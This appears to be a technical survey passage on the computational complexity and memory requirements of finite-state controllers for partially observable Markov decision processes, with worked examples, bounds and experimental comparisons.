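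If there is a third such place, where the agent must go left again, the one-node success rate becomes x²(1 − x). The best x is now 2/3 and the success rate is 4/27. If the agent faces the two-place route or the three-place route with equal probability, its success rate is

½ · [x(1 − x) + x²(1 − x)] = ½ · (x − x³)

which is highest at x = 1/√3. Nobody can write this number as a fraction, so the best policy no longer has an exact description of the kind that a proof in NP requires. If the threshold is slightly below the optimum, a nearby fraction such as 0.58 will do. But some systems of polynomials have only one solution, and it is irrational.

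A *parametric Markov chain* is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities contain unknowns, such as x and 1 − x here. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* shows that finding a randomised controller with k nodes is equivalent to choosing values for the unknowns in such a chain. The chain is the product chain with the controller's probabilities left unknown, and its valid choices of values correspond one-to-one with the k-node controllers. Transitions from world states that look alike share the same unknowns at each node, since the agent cannot treat those states differently.

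In the example with two places, let a two-node controller go left with probability x₁ at its first node and x₂ at its second, and let q be the probability that it changes node after going left. Its success rate is

x₁ · [q(1 − x₂) + (1 − q)(1 − x₁)]

which reaches 1 when x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and q = 1. In general, the number of unknowns grows with the number of observations, the number of actions and the square of the number of nodes. For ten observations and two actions, one node gives 10 unknowns and three nodes give 150.

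The equations for checking a controller are linear because its rules are known numbers. When a program also has to find the rules, the same equations contain products of unknown action probabilities and unknown success rates. This makes them polynomial equations, which puts the problem in ∃ℝ.

Jansen, Junges and Katoen (2022), in *Parameter Synthesis in Markov Models*, also show how to translate in the other direction, from a polynomial to a chain. Take −2x²y + y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1. The minus sign is a problem, since probabilities cannot be negative, but the expression can be rewritten as

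2(1 − x)xy + 2(1 − x)y + 2(1 − y) + y − 2

Adding 2 to the original polynomial and dividing by 8 gives a sum of four products with weights 2/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8. In the corresponding chain, the agent is placed at random on one of four paths with these probabilities, and otherwise it fails. Each factor in a product corresponds to a place on that path where the agent must make the right choice. All the places for x look alike, and so do all the places for y. The original polynomial can reach 1/2 if and only if some one-node policy reaches the goal with probability at least 5/16.

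Junges, Katoen and colleagues (2020), in *The Complexity of Reachability in Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, used this construction to prove that the problem is ∃ℝ-complete. Finding a good one-node policy is thus as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary polynomial in many variables has a real root. The proof covers requirements such as "at least 1/2". For "more than 1/2", they prove only that the problem is NP-hard. If a policy meets this stricter requirement, then so does one whose probabilities are all rational numbers.

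Junges and colleagues also describe an easier case, in which the number of unknowns is fixed and the running time grows only polynomially with the number of states. A designer who fixes the observations, the actions and the nodes can therefore enlarge the world without an exponential increase in running time. But the running time of the known exact methods grows exponentially with the number of unknowns, so going from 10 unknowns to 150 greatly increases it. Practical search programs usually don't guarantee finding the best controller.

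### Policies that see and remember nothing

Finding the best policy can be hard even for very simple agents. In *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2012), Vlassis, Littman and Barber studied "blind" controllers, which receive no observations, have no memory and draw every action from the same probability distribution. Finding the best blind controller is NP-hard if it can randomise. If it has to be deterministic, it can only repeat one action, so a program can find the best one by trying each action.

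Their proof can be stated as a patrol problem. A guard chooses a site at each step and is penalized if it is the same as the previous site or adjacent to it. A blind guard, which cannot tell where it was last, does best by choosing uniformly at random from the largest possible set of sites in which no two are adjacent. If this set has m sites, the guard is penalized on an average of 1/m of its steps. Finding the lowest possible penalty therefore requires finding the size of the largest such set, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

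The patrol problem is trivial for a two-node policy because the guard can alternate between two sites that are not adjacent and incur no penalty after the first step. A tighter memory limit can therefore make planning harder.

Vlassis and colleagues found that square roots add a further difficulty. Suppose an agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and cannot tell which. One room costs 2 per step and the other 3. Each room has its own exit action, and any other action leaves the agent where it is. With a discount factor of 8/9, the lowest expected total cost for a blind controller is 9(√2 + √3)²/20, or about 4.45. To decide whether a given budget is enough, a program has to compare √2 + √3 with some number.

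A calculator can settle the comparison when there are two square roots, but with n rooms the program has to compare a sum of n square roots with a whole number, and the two may match to many decimal places before they differ. Computer scientists suspected that a polynomial number of digits would always be enough, but by 2012 they had failed to prove it for more than 35 years. Nobody had even shown that the comparison was in NP. A proof that optimising blind controllers is in NP would have shown this too, so Vlassis and colleagues could only place their problem between NP and PSPACE. The later ∃ℝ-completeness result placed the general problem of optimising randomised controllers more precisely.

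### How large a controller may have to be

So far the number of nodes has been given. A designer who instead starts from a requirement needs to know how many nodes a policy must have to meet it, and that number can be much larger than the number of states in the world.

Suppose an agent starts at the first position of one of six ring-shaped corridors, which have 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 positions. It sees nothing and cannot tell which ring it is in. Each wait moves it forward by one position. Opening a door at the last position takes it to the goal, and opening one anywhere else drops it into a trap. To be certain of success, it has to open a door when it would be at the last position in all six rings. Because the lengths are different primes, this first happens after 30,029 waits.

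A controller needs 30,030 nodes to count that far. With fewer, it would return to some node before the right moment to open the door. A deterministic controller would then repeat the same loop forever and never open the door, while a randomised one would have some chance of skipping the loop and opening the door too early. The world has only 43 states, including the goal and the trap. Adding a seventh ring of 17 positions brings the world to 60 states and the controller to 510,510 nodes.

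Recording which of the 30,030 nodes the controller is in takes only 15 bits. The product chain has at most about 1.3 million pairs, which a model checker can handle. Almost-sure reachability also has a general upper limit of 2ⁿ − 1 nodes for n states, because if any policy succeeds with probability 1, so does a controller with one node for each set of possible states.

For quantitative reachability, no such formula exists, although finite memory is always enough. If some policy reaches the goal with probability greater than 0.9, the probability that it has reached the goal must already exceed 0.9 after some finite number of steps. A controller that remembers everything up to that step, and does anything afterwards, also reaches the goal with probability greater than 0.9. But, as with avoiding bad states forever, no program can calculate a sufficient number of nodes. Such a program could be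 used to decide an undecidable problem, here by solving the polynomial system for controllers of that size. The number of nodes needed in the worst case must therefore grow faster than any function that a program can compute.

A designer can still search exhaustively through controllers with one node, then two, and so on. The search will eventually find a good enough controller if one exists. Otherwise it never ends, and the designer has no general way to know whether to keep waiting.

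Similar limits apply to an agent that runs forever and tries to maximise its average reward per step. Chatterjee, Saona and Ziliotto (2022) proved in *Finite-Memory Strategies in POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* that for any margin above zero, some controller with finite memory comes within that margin of the best possible average. But whether the agent can achieve a given average is still undecidable. A program that tries larger and larger controllers will approach the best average, but in general it cannot compute how close it has come.

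Discounting makes it possible to compute an upper limit on the number of nodes a controller needs to come close to the optimum, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, everything after the first 66 steps adds less than 0.01 to the total. A controller that remembers all its observations for 66 steps can therefore come within 0.01 of the optimum. With two possible observations, such a controller needs about 7 × 10¹⁹ nodes. Far fewer may be enough in a particular world, but this argument cannot show that.

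### When the designer has several models

All these results assume that the designer knows exactly how the world works. In *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026) consider a designer who has a list of possible models and wants a policy that does as well as possible in the worst of them. The task has a fixed number of steps, and the controller may use different rules at different steps.

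With a single model, some deterministic controller is always among the best of its size in this setting, so the problem is NP-complete. With several models, the agent may need to randomise to hedge between them. Suppose a blind agent makes two moves. In one model it succeeds only by going left twice, and in the other only by going right twice. If it has one node, its two choices must be independent, so the best it can do is toss a coin for each move, which gives a success rate of 1/4 in each model. With two nodes, it can toss a coin once, remember the result and make the same move twice, which raises the success rate to 1/2.

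Independent random choices again lead to polynomials, and Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the best controller of a given size for several models is ∃ℝ-complete. Their proof treats the agent's choices at different steps as those of teammates who face a common opponent and cannot coordinate their coin tosses.

For blind agents, allowing more memory at run time can make the best policy easier to find. With n models, at least one best policy chooses at random among at most n fixed sequences of actions. If the controller has at least n nodes, it can record which sequence it chose, and the problem becomes NP-complete. If the designer allows only a fixed fraction of n nodes, even 99 per cent, the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete.

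This does not carry over to agents that make observations. Their problem is still ∃ℝ-complete with n nodes, because the agent may have to use all its memory to remember what it has observed, leaving none to coordinate its random choices. Bovy and colleagues leave open whether more memory would put the problem in NP.

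## How much performance must a memory limit cost?

The memory gap D(B) measures how far the best controller with memory limit B falls short of the best unrestricted policy. Even a perfect search over controllers within that limit cannot reduce this gap. In the corridor with three cues, D(0) is 0.396, D(1) is 0.048 and D(2) is 0. The gap never grows as B increases, because a larger controller can leave its extra nodes unused.

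A designer who knows the value of the best unrestricted policy can get an upper bound on D(B) by subtracting the value of any B-bit controller from it. A lower bound is harder to get because it must hold for every B-bit controller, including those nobody has tried. But the designer can use it to decide when to stop searching for a better B-bit controller and add memory instead.

Kutay and colleagues define D(B) for controllers whose rules can change with time, which in effect gives the agent a clock that uses none of its memory. An ordinary controller has no such clock, so it may lose more than D(B) but never less. Any lower bound on D(B) therefore applies to ordinary controllers too.

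### Early comparisons

*Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) gives an example of how badly an agent without memory can do. The example has two states that look alike to the agent and two actions, A and B. In one state, A earns a reward of R and B earns −R, and in the other state the rewards are swapped. The action that earns R moves the agent to the other state, and the action that earns −R leaves it where it is.

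With R = 1 and a discount factor of 0.95, an agent that could see the state would earn 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 20. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action earns 1 on the first step at best and loses 1 on every later step, so its total is at most 1 − 19 = −18. A memoryless agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step has an expected total of 0. An agent that alternates between A and B loses 1 on the first step at worst and earns 1 on every later step, so its total is at least 18.

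Alternating takes two nodes, or one node and a clock. If the two starting states are equally likely, alternating has a value of 19, the most any policy can achieve, while the best one-node controller without a clock has a value of 0. Kutay and colleagues' definition doesn't count the clock as memory, so D(0) is 0. A small D(B) therefore doesn't guarantee that a controller with the same memory but no clock will do well.

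Confusing just two states can turn almost the highest possible total reward into almost the lowest. This matters more than the absolute size of the loss. Singh and colleagues point out that increasing R can make the loss as large as anyone likes, but that only changes the units.

In many tasks, a memory limit reduces performance less. Lusena and colleagues computed the best policies for McCallum's maze, a standard test problem, and found a value of 7.63 with one memory state and 11.27 with two, three or four. *Learning Policies with External Memory* notes that memoryless policies do fairly well in many partially observable tasks.

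A designer can also lose value because the search misses the best controller. In McCallum's maze, a local search program from Lusena's group found a best policy in 34 per cent of runs with two memory states and in 63 per cent with four. But spare memory hurt the search in one small grid world, where going from two states to four lowered the success rate from 12 to 3 per cent. A poor search result therefore doesn't show that the memory is too small.

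### Decisions that need memory

A controller performs worse when it treats two situations alike but they require different actions. If they require the same action now and later, confusing them does not reduce performance. Memory is also unnecessary when the current observation distinguishes them.

Kutay and colleagues turn this into a lower bound using what they call a *decision witness*. For a chosen time t, a witness gives each belief one of N labels, or no label if the choice of action matters too little. It must satisfy three conditions:

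- For each label and current observation, there is one best action.
- Under the same observation, different labels have different best actions.
- Any other action lowers the expected total reward by at least a fixed margin η, even if the agent acts optimally from then on.

At the junction in the corridor, the labels could be "most cues pointed right" and "most cues pointed left". If the cues disagreed, the belief in the majority side is 0.8, so a wrong turn lowers the chance of success by 0.6, from 0.8 to 0.2. If all three agreed, a wrong turn lowers it by about 0.97. The margin has to hold in both cases, so η is the smaller drop, 0.6.

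Kutay and colleagues prove that every controller with B bits loses at least

γᵗ · η · P(E) · e

The factor γᵗ is the usual discount for time t. The other three factors are:

- η, the cost of a wrong action.
- P(E), the probability that the agent is in a labelled situation at time t.
- e, a lower limit on how often the agent gets the label wrong when it has only the current observation and B bits about the past.

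The proof splits the total loss into one shortfall per step, which measures how much worse the controller's action was than the best action at that point. No shortfall can be negative, so a good later step never cancels an earlier one. The shortfall at any one step, or the sum over several steps, is therefore a lower limit on the total loss.

Without memory, the agent in the corridor gets the label wrong half the time, because the two labels are equally likely and the junction always looks the same. With P(E) = 1 and no discounting, the bound is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. The true gap is 0.396. The bound is lower because it counts every wrong turn as a loss of 0.6, although the loss is 0.97 for some.

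### From missing information to wrong actions

Kutay and colleagues use Fano's inequality, a standard result of information theory, to calculate e in general. Suppose the agent guesses the label and is wrong with probability p. Someone who knows the label could remove the agent's remaining uncertainty by using one bit to say whether the guess is right and, if it is wrong, at most log₂ N more bits to name the correct label. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most 1 + p · log₂ N bits on average.

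That uncertainty also equals H − I, where H is the uncertainty about the label after the current observation and I is the information that memory adds, which is at most B bits. Putting the two together gives

p ≥ (H − I − 1) / log₂ N

For example, with 1,024 equally likely labels, an uninformative observation and four bits of memory, the agent is wrong at least (10 − 4 − 1)/10 = 50 per cent of the time.

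Fano's inequality holds for any probabilities, but the bound it gives can be far below the true error rate. In this example, counting gives a much tighter bound. Four bits allow at most 16 different guesses, so the agent is right at most 16 times in 1,024 and wrong more than 98 per cent of the time. With only two labels, H is at most one bit, so Fano's inequality always gives a bound of zero, even in the corridor, where counting shows a loss of 0.3.

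A more serious weakness is that the theorem allows memory to hold any B-bit summary of the full history, while a real controller has to update its memory one step at a time. In the corridor, one bit is enough to record which way the majority pointed, so the witness bound at the junction is zero for B = 1. But a two-node controller cannot compute the majority step by step, and D(1) is 0.048.

The same problem arises whenever an agent has at least as many memory nodes as actions. Each label needs its own action, so there cannot be more labels than actions, and the memory can hold the label. The bound is then zero, even if the agent also needs memory for later decisions.

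P(E) can also be hard to calculate because it depends on the controller, and an agent might avoid the situations in which its poor memory would matter. A lower bound on D(B) must therefore take the minimum over all controllers. In both tasks for which Kutay and colleagues calculate the bound, actions don't affect the world, so P(E) is the same for every controller.

### A task where the bound is exact

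In the main example, an object moves around a ring of K places, shifting by a small random amount at each step. The agent must name the object's current place and earns 1 if it is right. With probability q, the sensor acts as a beacon and shows the place. Otherwise it acts as an odometer and shows only how far the object has just moved. The first reading always comes from the beacon.

An agent with unlimited memory always knows its position, because it can add up its moves since the last beacon reading. It receives a reward of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ).

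Now suppose the agent has B bits and receives an odometer reading. It can be in at most 2^B memory nodes, so it has at most 2^B different answers to that reading. All K places are equally likely, and the odometer gives no information about which one is right. The agent's answer is therefore correct with probability at most 2^B/K. In terms of the theorem, the labels are the K places, η is 1, P(E) is 1 − q and e is 1 − 2^B/K. Adding up the losses from step 1 onwards gives

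D(B) = [γ(1 − q)/(1 − γ)] · (1 − 2^B/K)

This is an equality when 2^B divides K, because Kutay and colleagues also give a controller that loses exactly this much. With K = 16, q = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, the best total is 20, and the formula gives:

| Bits | Nodes | Success rate on odometer steps | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 3.97 | 16.03 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/8 | 5.04 | 14.96 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 7.18 | 12.83 |
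| 3 | 8 | 1/2 | 11.45 | 8.55 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

If the places are numbered from 0 to 15, the best two-bit controller stores the remainder after dividing the object's place by 4. When the remainder is 3 and the object moves forward by one, the new remainder is 0. The controller can update the remainder without error for as long as it runs, and its guess is always one of four possible places.

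Storing the remainder works better here than storing which quarter of the ring the object is in, because the agent needs the exact place and a near miss earns no more than a guess on the far side of the ring. Information about the quarter also gets worse with every move. If the agent knows only that the object is somewhere in places 0 to 3, and the object moves forward by one, the agent cannot tell whether the object has crossed into the next quarter. If near misses earned something, the quarter could be worth more, at least soon after a beacon reading.

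In this task, each extra bit of memory reduces the loss by more than the one before. The first reduces it by 1.07 and the fourth by 8.55. In the corridor, the second bit helps less than the first (0.048 compared with 0.348). A designer who sees little improvement from one extra bit therefore cannot conclude that the next will also help little.

The result is less precise if the sensor sometimes fails. If one reading in ten is lost, the formulas of Kutay and colleagues put the two-bit loss between 6.8 and 15.0. The lower figure counts only steps at which an unbroken run of readings would have revealed the exact place. The upper figure assumes that an agent with unlimited memory is never wrong, which overstates its performance when readings are lost.

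Their other example shows that a bound can be correct but too small to be useful. The agent has to tell which of K sources is active from a stream of noisy binary readings, where each source produces 1s at its own rate. With 16 sources and one bit of memory, the bound is positive only after more than 3,700 readings from the same source, because 16 rates between 0 and 1 are hard to tell apart. With a discount factor of 0.95, a reward that far in the future has a weight below 10⁻⁸⁰.

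### How close can a constructed controller get?

Kutay and colleagues also propose a method for building small controllers, called RECAP. Each memory node stands for a representative belief about the current state, before the new observation arrives. At each step the controller:

1. updates the representative belief with the new observation;
2. asks a planning program for the best action under the updated belief;
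3. predicts the next belief from the world model;
4. moves to the node whose representative is closest to that prediction.

A designer can compute the result for every node and observation in advance and store it in a table. The policy is then an ordinary controller that a model checker can analyse.

To choose the representatives, RECAP collects 256 beliefs from simulated runs, starts with a widely spaced selection, and swaps beliefs in and out until the score stops improving. The score gives half its weight to the reward lost when the agent acts on a representative instead of the true belief, and the other half to how close the representatives are to the collected beliefs and to the beliefs one step later.

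Kutay and colleagues prove an upper limit on RECAP's loss, but it does not cover the controllers they tested, so the evidence for RECAP comes from their experiments. Before each update, RECAP mixes the stored belief with a fixed default belief, which has a weight of 0.02 in the experiments. With that weight, the proof requires a discount factor below about 0.01, which means rewards after the first step hardly count. With a discount factor of 0.95, the proof would require a default belief weight above 0.65.

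They tested it on 11 standard problems with 2 to 4 bits of memory. For each problem they built three controllers from different random seeds and ran each for 1,000 episodes of at most 128 steps. The table gives average discounted rewards. "Best alternative" is the highest score among six other methods with the same memory, including a window of recent observations. The last column gives the score of a planner that tracks the full belief.

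| Problem | States | Bits | RECAP | Best alternative | Window | Full belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| paint | 4 | 2 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| marking | 9 | 2 | 2.73 | 2.58 | 2.56 | 2.75 |
| saci_s12 | 12 | 2 | 14.65 | 14.65 | −4.22 | 14.65 |
| line4_2goals | 4 | 2 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| shuttle | 8 | 3 | 32.94 | 28.23 | 0.00 | 32.94 |
| network | 7 | 3 | 272.62 | 275.60 | −108.57 | 290.10 |
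| 1d_noisy | 4 | 3 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.02 | 1.24 |
| query_s2 | 9 | 3 | 355.80 | 355.43 | 247.24 | 356.43 |
| mini_hall2 | 13 | 4 | 2.72 | 2.72 | 0.19 | 2.72 |
| 4x4 | 16 | 4 | 3.71 | 1.48 | 0.61 | 3.73 |
| 4x5x2 | 39 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 2.08 |

RECAP matches the full-belief planner on five problems and comes within one per cent of it on three more. The window often does much worse. The shuttle problem has five possible observations, so an eight-node window can hold only one observation at a time. Windows can do well in other kinds of worlds, as the next section explains.

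RECAP's clear failure is on 4x5x2, a two-level grid with ambiguous landmarks, where it earns 0.60 and the full-belief planner earns 2.08. The difference of 1.48 may not equal D(4), because a better 16-node controller may exist and the full-belief planner is only approximate, so the true optimum may be above 2.08. The decision-witness bound doesn't help either, because the agent has only four actions and the bound is therefore zero with 16 nodes.

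On 1d_noisy, RECAP falls short by 0.13, but the memory limit is not the cause, since another method reaches 1.24 with the same eight nodes.

These problems are small, and the memory limits are not very strict. In seven of the 11, the controller has at least as many nodes as the world has states, so it could store its single best guess of the state. The largest problem has 39 states, whereas Hudák and colleagues checked three-node controllers in worlds with up to 520,000 states. RECAP does worst on the largest problem, but one case is not enough to tell whether size is the reason.

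### Randomness in place of memory

An agent with too little memory can sometimes make up for it by choosing at random, which an agent with unlimited memory and a known model never needs to do. *Why Be Random?* (Icard, 2019) gives the standard argument for why such an agent doesn't need randomness: the expected value of a random choice is a weighted average of the values of its options, so it cannot be higher than the value of the best option.

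The argument applies to whole plans. An agent that could remember one coin toss would be choosing at random between fixed plans, and the best of those plans would do at least as well. A forgetful agent has to toss again each time it reaches a place that looks the same, so it can produce mixed sequences, such as left then right, that none of its fixed rules can produce. This is why a coin toss helped in the earlier example with success rate x(1 − x). Icard argues that randomness provably helps an agent with finite memory, even if the agent is otherwise ideal.

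*The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that a memoryless policy does not need to randomize its action for any observation that only one state can produce. When it does randomize, the best probabilities depend on the task. In a three-state example from *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024), where the agent sees nothing useful, the best memoryless policy takes one of its two actions with probability about 0.39.

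Randomness often replaces only part of what memory would provide. In Singh and colleagues' example, the coin raises the total from −18 to 0, but one bit of memory raises it to at least 18. The coin keeps the agent from getting stuck in the same mistake, but the agent still chooses wrongly half the time.

In the wait-or-commit example of Asadi and colleagues, randomness seems to replace memory almost completely. A one-node controller that rarely commits can succeed as often as one that counts its waits, but it is slower and can match that success rate only because the task has no time limit.

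If time matters, the one-node controller does worse. Suppose success is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.95 and each wait moves the world to the second state with probability 1/2. The best plan is to wait four times and then commit, which takes five nodes and is worth 0.95⁴ × (1 − 1/16), or about 0.76. The best one-node controller is worth only 0.53. It commits with probability about 0.14 at each step, which balances delay against the risk of failure.

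*Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) gives a similar example with three states that look alike. A memoryless agent that always goes up reaches the goal with probability 2/3. If it goes up with probability p, where 0 < p < 1, it succeeds with probability 2/3 + p/3. This approaches 1 as p does, but at p = 1 the policy is deterministic and the success probability drops back to 2/3. A deterministic controller with memory reaches the goal with certainty.

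They also applied the idea by having people steer an agent through a simulated grid while a program recorded how often the players chose each action after each observation. The players could remember what they had seen, but the resulting policy had no memory. It chose actions at random according to the recorded frequencies, and a model checker could still analyse it.

Randomness can be useful even when an agent sees the state perfectly. Suppose a robot in a hallway has to keep visiting the rooms at both ends for ever. If it always turns the same way, it visits only one room. It could use one bit to remember where it went last, or toss a coin each time, which keeps it visiting both rooms with probability 1. Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, prove that in fully observed decision processes, randomised memoryless policies are optimal for a broad class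 of requirements about what happens infinitely often.

The evidence is mixed when states are hidden. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) cites several reports of randomized memoryless policies outperforming deterministic ones, but also 2023 experiments that cast doubt on how general this is. It also cites a 2008 proof that deterministic policies using a long enough finite history can come arbitrarily close to the performance of the best deterministic policy.

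For some requirements, randomness cannot replace memory at all. Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger (2009), in *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how many memory nodes an agent may need in the worst case, as the number of world states grows:

| Requirement | Deterministic controller | Randomised controller |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with some positive probability | Linear | One node |
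| Reach the goal with probability 1 | Exponential | Exponential |
| Stay safe for ever with some positive probability | Exponential | Exponential |
| Stay safe for ever with probability 1 | Exponential | Exponential |

The result in the first row holds because, if any path leads to the goal, an agent that picks every action at random will follow that path with some positive probability. But that probability may be tiny. If the agent has four actions to choose from at each step and only one sequence of 20 actions works, it succeeds about once in a trillion attempts.

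When an agent has to stay safe with probability 1, choosing actions at random doesn't help. Every action it might take must be safe, so it could instead pick one of them and always take that one. If two situations look alike and no single action is safe in both, the agent has to remember which one it is in.

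## When is a short memory enough?

In some environments, old observations soon stop mattering because recent ones already provide almost all the information the agent could have. A window policy, which keeps only the last L observations and the actions between them, can then perform almost as well as the best unrestricted policy. Most theorems about how large L must be rely on *filter stability*, where the "filter" is the rule that updates a belief.

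### How beliefs converge

Suppose a valve is either open or closed. At each step it switches with probability 0.1, and a sensor then reports its position correctly with probability 0.8. Two agents receive the same five reports but start with opposite beliefs. The table shows the probability that each agent assigns to "open".

| Report | Start | Open | Open | Closed | Open | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
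| First agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Second agent | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

After five reports, the agents' initial beliefs hardly matter. The surprising third report widens the gap between their beliefs for one step, so most theorems concern the average gap over all the reports that might arrive. A filter is stable if this average shrinks to zero whenever the mistaken agent starts without ruling out anything true.

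An agent's belief depends on what it believed L steps ago and on its observations and actions since then. A window policy has access only to those observations and actions, but it can start from a fixed default belief and use them to update it. If the filter is stable, the result is usually close to the correct belief.

This also makes planning easier. The designer can treat each possible window as a fully observed state and use ordinary dynamic programming to find an action for each one. That avoids the polynomial equations that make the search for a general controller hard.

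### Kara and Yüksel's bound

Kara and Yüksel (2020), in *Near Optimality of Finite Memory Feedback Policies*, related the loss to the length of the window. Their bound uses the overlap between two probability distributions, which is the sum, over all outcomes, of the smaller of the two probabilities. Let w(T) be the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two states under the same action, and w(O) the smallest overlap between the observation distributions of any two states. The contraction coefficient is

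c = (1 − w(T)) · (2 − w(O))

Each step multiplies the average gap between two beliefs by at most c. The first factor is small when the world shuffles its states thoroughly. The second allows for the fact that Bayes' rule can enlarge a disagreement, at worst doubling it. If c is below 1, the best window policy loses at most

K · (cγ)ᴸ⁻¹

where γ is the discount factor and K depends on the discount factor, the rewards and the world, but not on L.

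The proof works only for small discount factors, which makes the agent very short-sighted. Kara and Yüksel (2021), in *Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs*, removed this restriction by matching each history to the window with the same contents, instead of to the window with the nearest belief. Combined with the contraction coefficient, their new bound limits the loss, counted from the moment the window is full, to

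4R · cᴸ⁻¹ / (1 − γ)²

where R is the largest reward or cost in a single step.

For the valve, w(T) is 0.2 and w(O) is 0.4, so c is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28 and there is no guarantee, even though the beliefs converge. If the valve switched with probability 0.3, c would be 0.64. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.8, no policy could earn more than 5 in total, and the loss would be at most 4.4 for L = 8, 0.74 for L = 12, 0.12 for L = 16 and 0.02 for L = 20.

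The true loss can be far smaller. Kara and Yüksel simulated an agent that must decide when to repair a machine whose condition it sees only through a noisy sensor. The sensor was wrong 30 per cent of the time in one setting, where c was 1.26, and 1 per cent of the time in another, where c was 1.78. In both settings the loss fell as the window grew, and it fell faster with the better sensor, although c was higher. They measured losses against the longest window tested, so the loss for that window is necessarily zero. In a third setting, their formula gives c = 0.98, and the 2021 bound would not drop below the worst possible total cost until L reached 150.

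*Refined Bounds on Near Optimality Finite Window Policies in POMDPs* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2024) makes two improvements, both valid for every discount factor. The first is to measure the gap between beliefs so that confusing neighbouring states counts less than confusing distant ones. This helps when states are positions on a continuous scale. If there are finitely many states, all equally far apart, the rate is still c.

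Their second improvement covers every sequence of observations instead of the average. It requires that every observation be possible in every state and that the world mix its states well. The gap also shrinks more slowly. In a three-state example with a sensor that errs 30 per cent of the time, by their formula the gap shrinks to 0.86 of its size at each step in the worst case, compared with 0.7 on average. Under either set of conditions, the window has to grow only with the logarithm of 1/ε to bring the loss below ε.

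### Observability

A designer often cannot change how the world moves, but may be able to buy a better sensor. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, therefore placed a condition on the sensor alone. Different beliefs about the state must lead to measurably different predictions about the next observation. Formally, a world is *observable* with constant ω if, for any two beliefs b and b′,

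‖Ob − Ob′‖₁ ≥ ω · ‖b − b′‖₁

Here Ob is the distribution of observations that belief b predicts, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The valve's sensor has ω = 0.6. A sensor that shows the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has ω = 0.5, however many states there are.

Golowich and colleagues proved that if one agent starts from the correct belief and the other from the uniform one, the average gap after t steps is at most

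S · (1 − ω⁴)ᵗ

where S is the number of states. With ten states and ω = 0.5, this guarantees a gap below 0.01 after 108 steps. For a task of H steps and a permitted loss of ε, the required window length is of order

log(SH/ε) / ω⁴

The bound's constant factor is unspecified. A related argument gives log²(SH/ε)/ω², which is better when the sensor is weak. Earlier work had shown only that the gap shrinks polynomially, so the window had to grow as a power of the task length H. With a logarithmic bound, doubling the task length adds only a fixed number of steps to the window.

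The resulting planning time is *quasipolynomial*, which is more than polynomial but much less than exponential. Golowich and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, a standard conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time.

It is not enough for every two states to look different. Suppose state 1 shows a or b, state 2 shows c or d, state 3 shows a or c, and state 4 shows b or d, each with equal probability. Any two of these states show the letters with different probabilities. But an agent that thinks states 1 and 2 are equally likely expects all four letters equally often, and so does an agent that thinks states 3 and 4 are equally likely, so ω is zero. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning remains hard if the condition covers only pairs of states.

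Observability also requires at least as many possible observations as states. Kaelbling and colleagues' row of four squares doesn't meet this requirement because three of the squares look alike.

### Decodability

*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, November 2026) gives a weaker condition. A world is *decodable* with constant ρ if some rule can guess the state from one observation and be right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state. The rule may guess at random. In the example with four letters, the agent can toss a coin between the two states that fit the letter it sees, so ρ is 1/2 although ω is zero. More generally, if each observation fits at most m states, ρ is at least 1/m.

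If the agent guesses at every step, the probability that L guesses in a row are all wrong is at most (1 − ρ)ᴸ, which is less than e^(−ρL). A stretch of log(1/δ)/ρ steps therefore contains a correct guess with probability at least 1 − δ. For ρ = 1/2 and δ = 0.01, that is about nine steps.

An agent that knew which guess was correct could discard everything before it and calculate its belief from that state onwards. It does not know, so the proof has it keep two things:

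- its observations, actions and guesses over the last L steps;
- for each of those steps, the probability that the most recent correct guess happened then.

These L probabilities can carry information from long before the window began. The proof rounds them so that the summary takes finitely many values, then uses dynamic programming to find a policy that is close to optimal, without requiring the filter to forget.

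Suppose an agent sees one cue showing whether a reward is on the left or the right, then sees nothing for a thousand steps. Two agents that interpreted the cue differently would disagree forever, so the filter is not stable. Yet an agent that guessed the side by tossing a coin would be right half the time, so ρ is still 1/2. The cue is no longer in the window, but the stored probabilities preserve what the agent learned from it.

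Dobson and colleagues prove that observability implies decodability, with ρ at least a constant times ω². They also construct a world where forgetting takes a number of steps proportional to the number of states, which is too slow for the window argument, but where decodability still allows planning in quasipolynomial time. Decodability is also easier to check, because a linear program finds the best ρ in polynomial time, whereas computing the best ω is NP-hard.

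Decodability still requires a highly informative sensor. The agent makes one guess per observation, so its probabilities of guessing each state correctly add up to at most the number of possible observations. With a million states and ten observations, ρ is therefore at most 1/100,000, and L is hundreds of thousands of steps.

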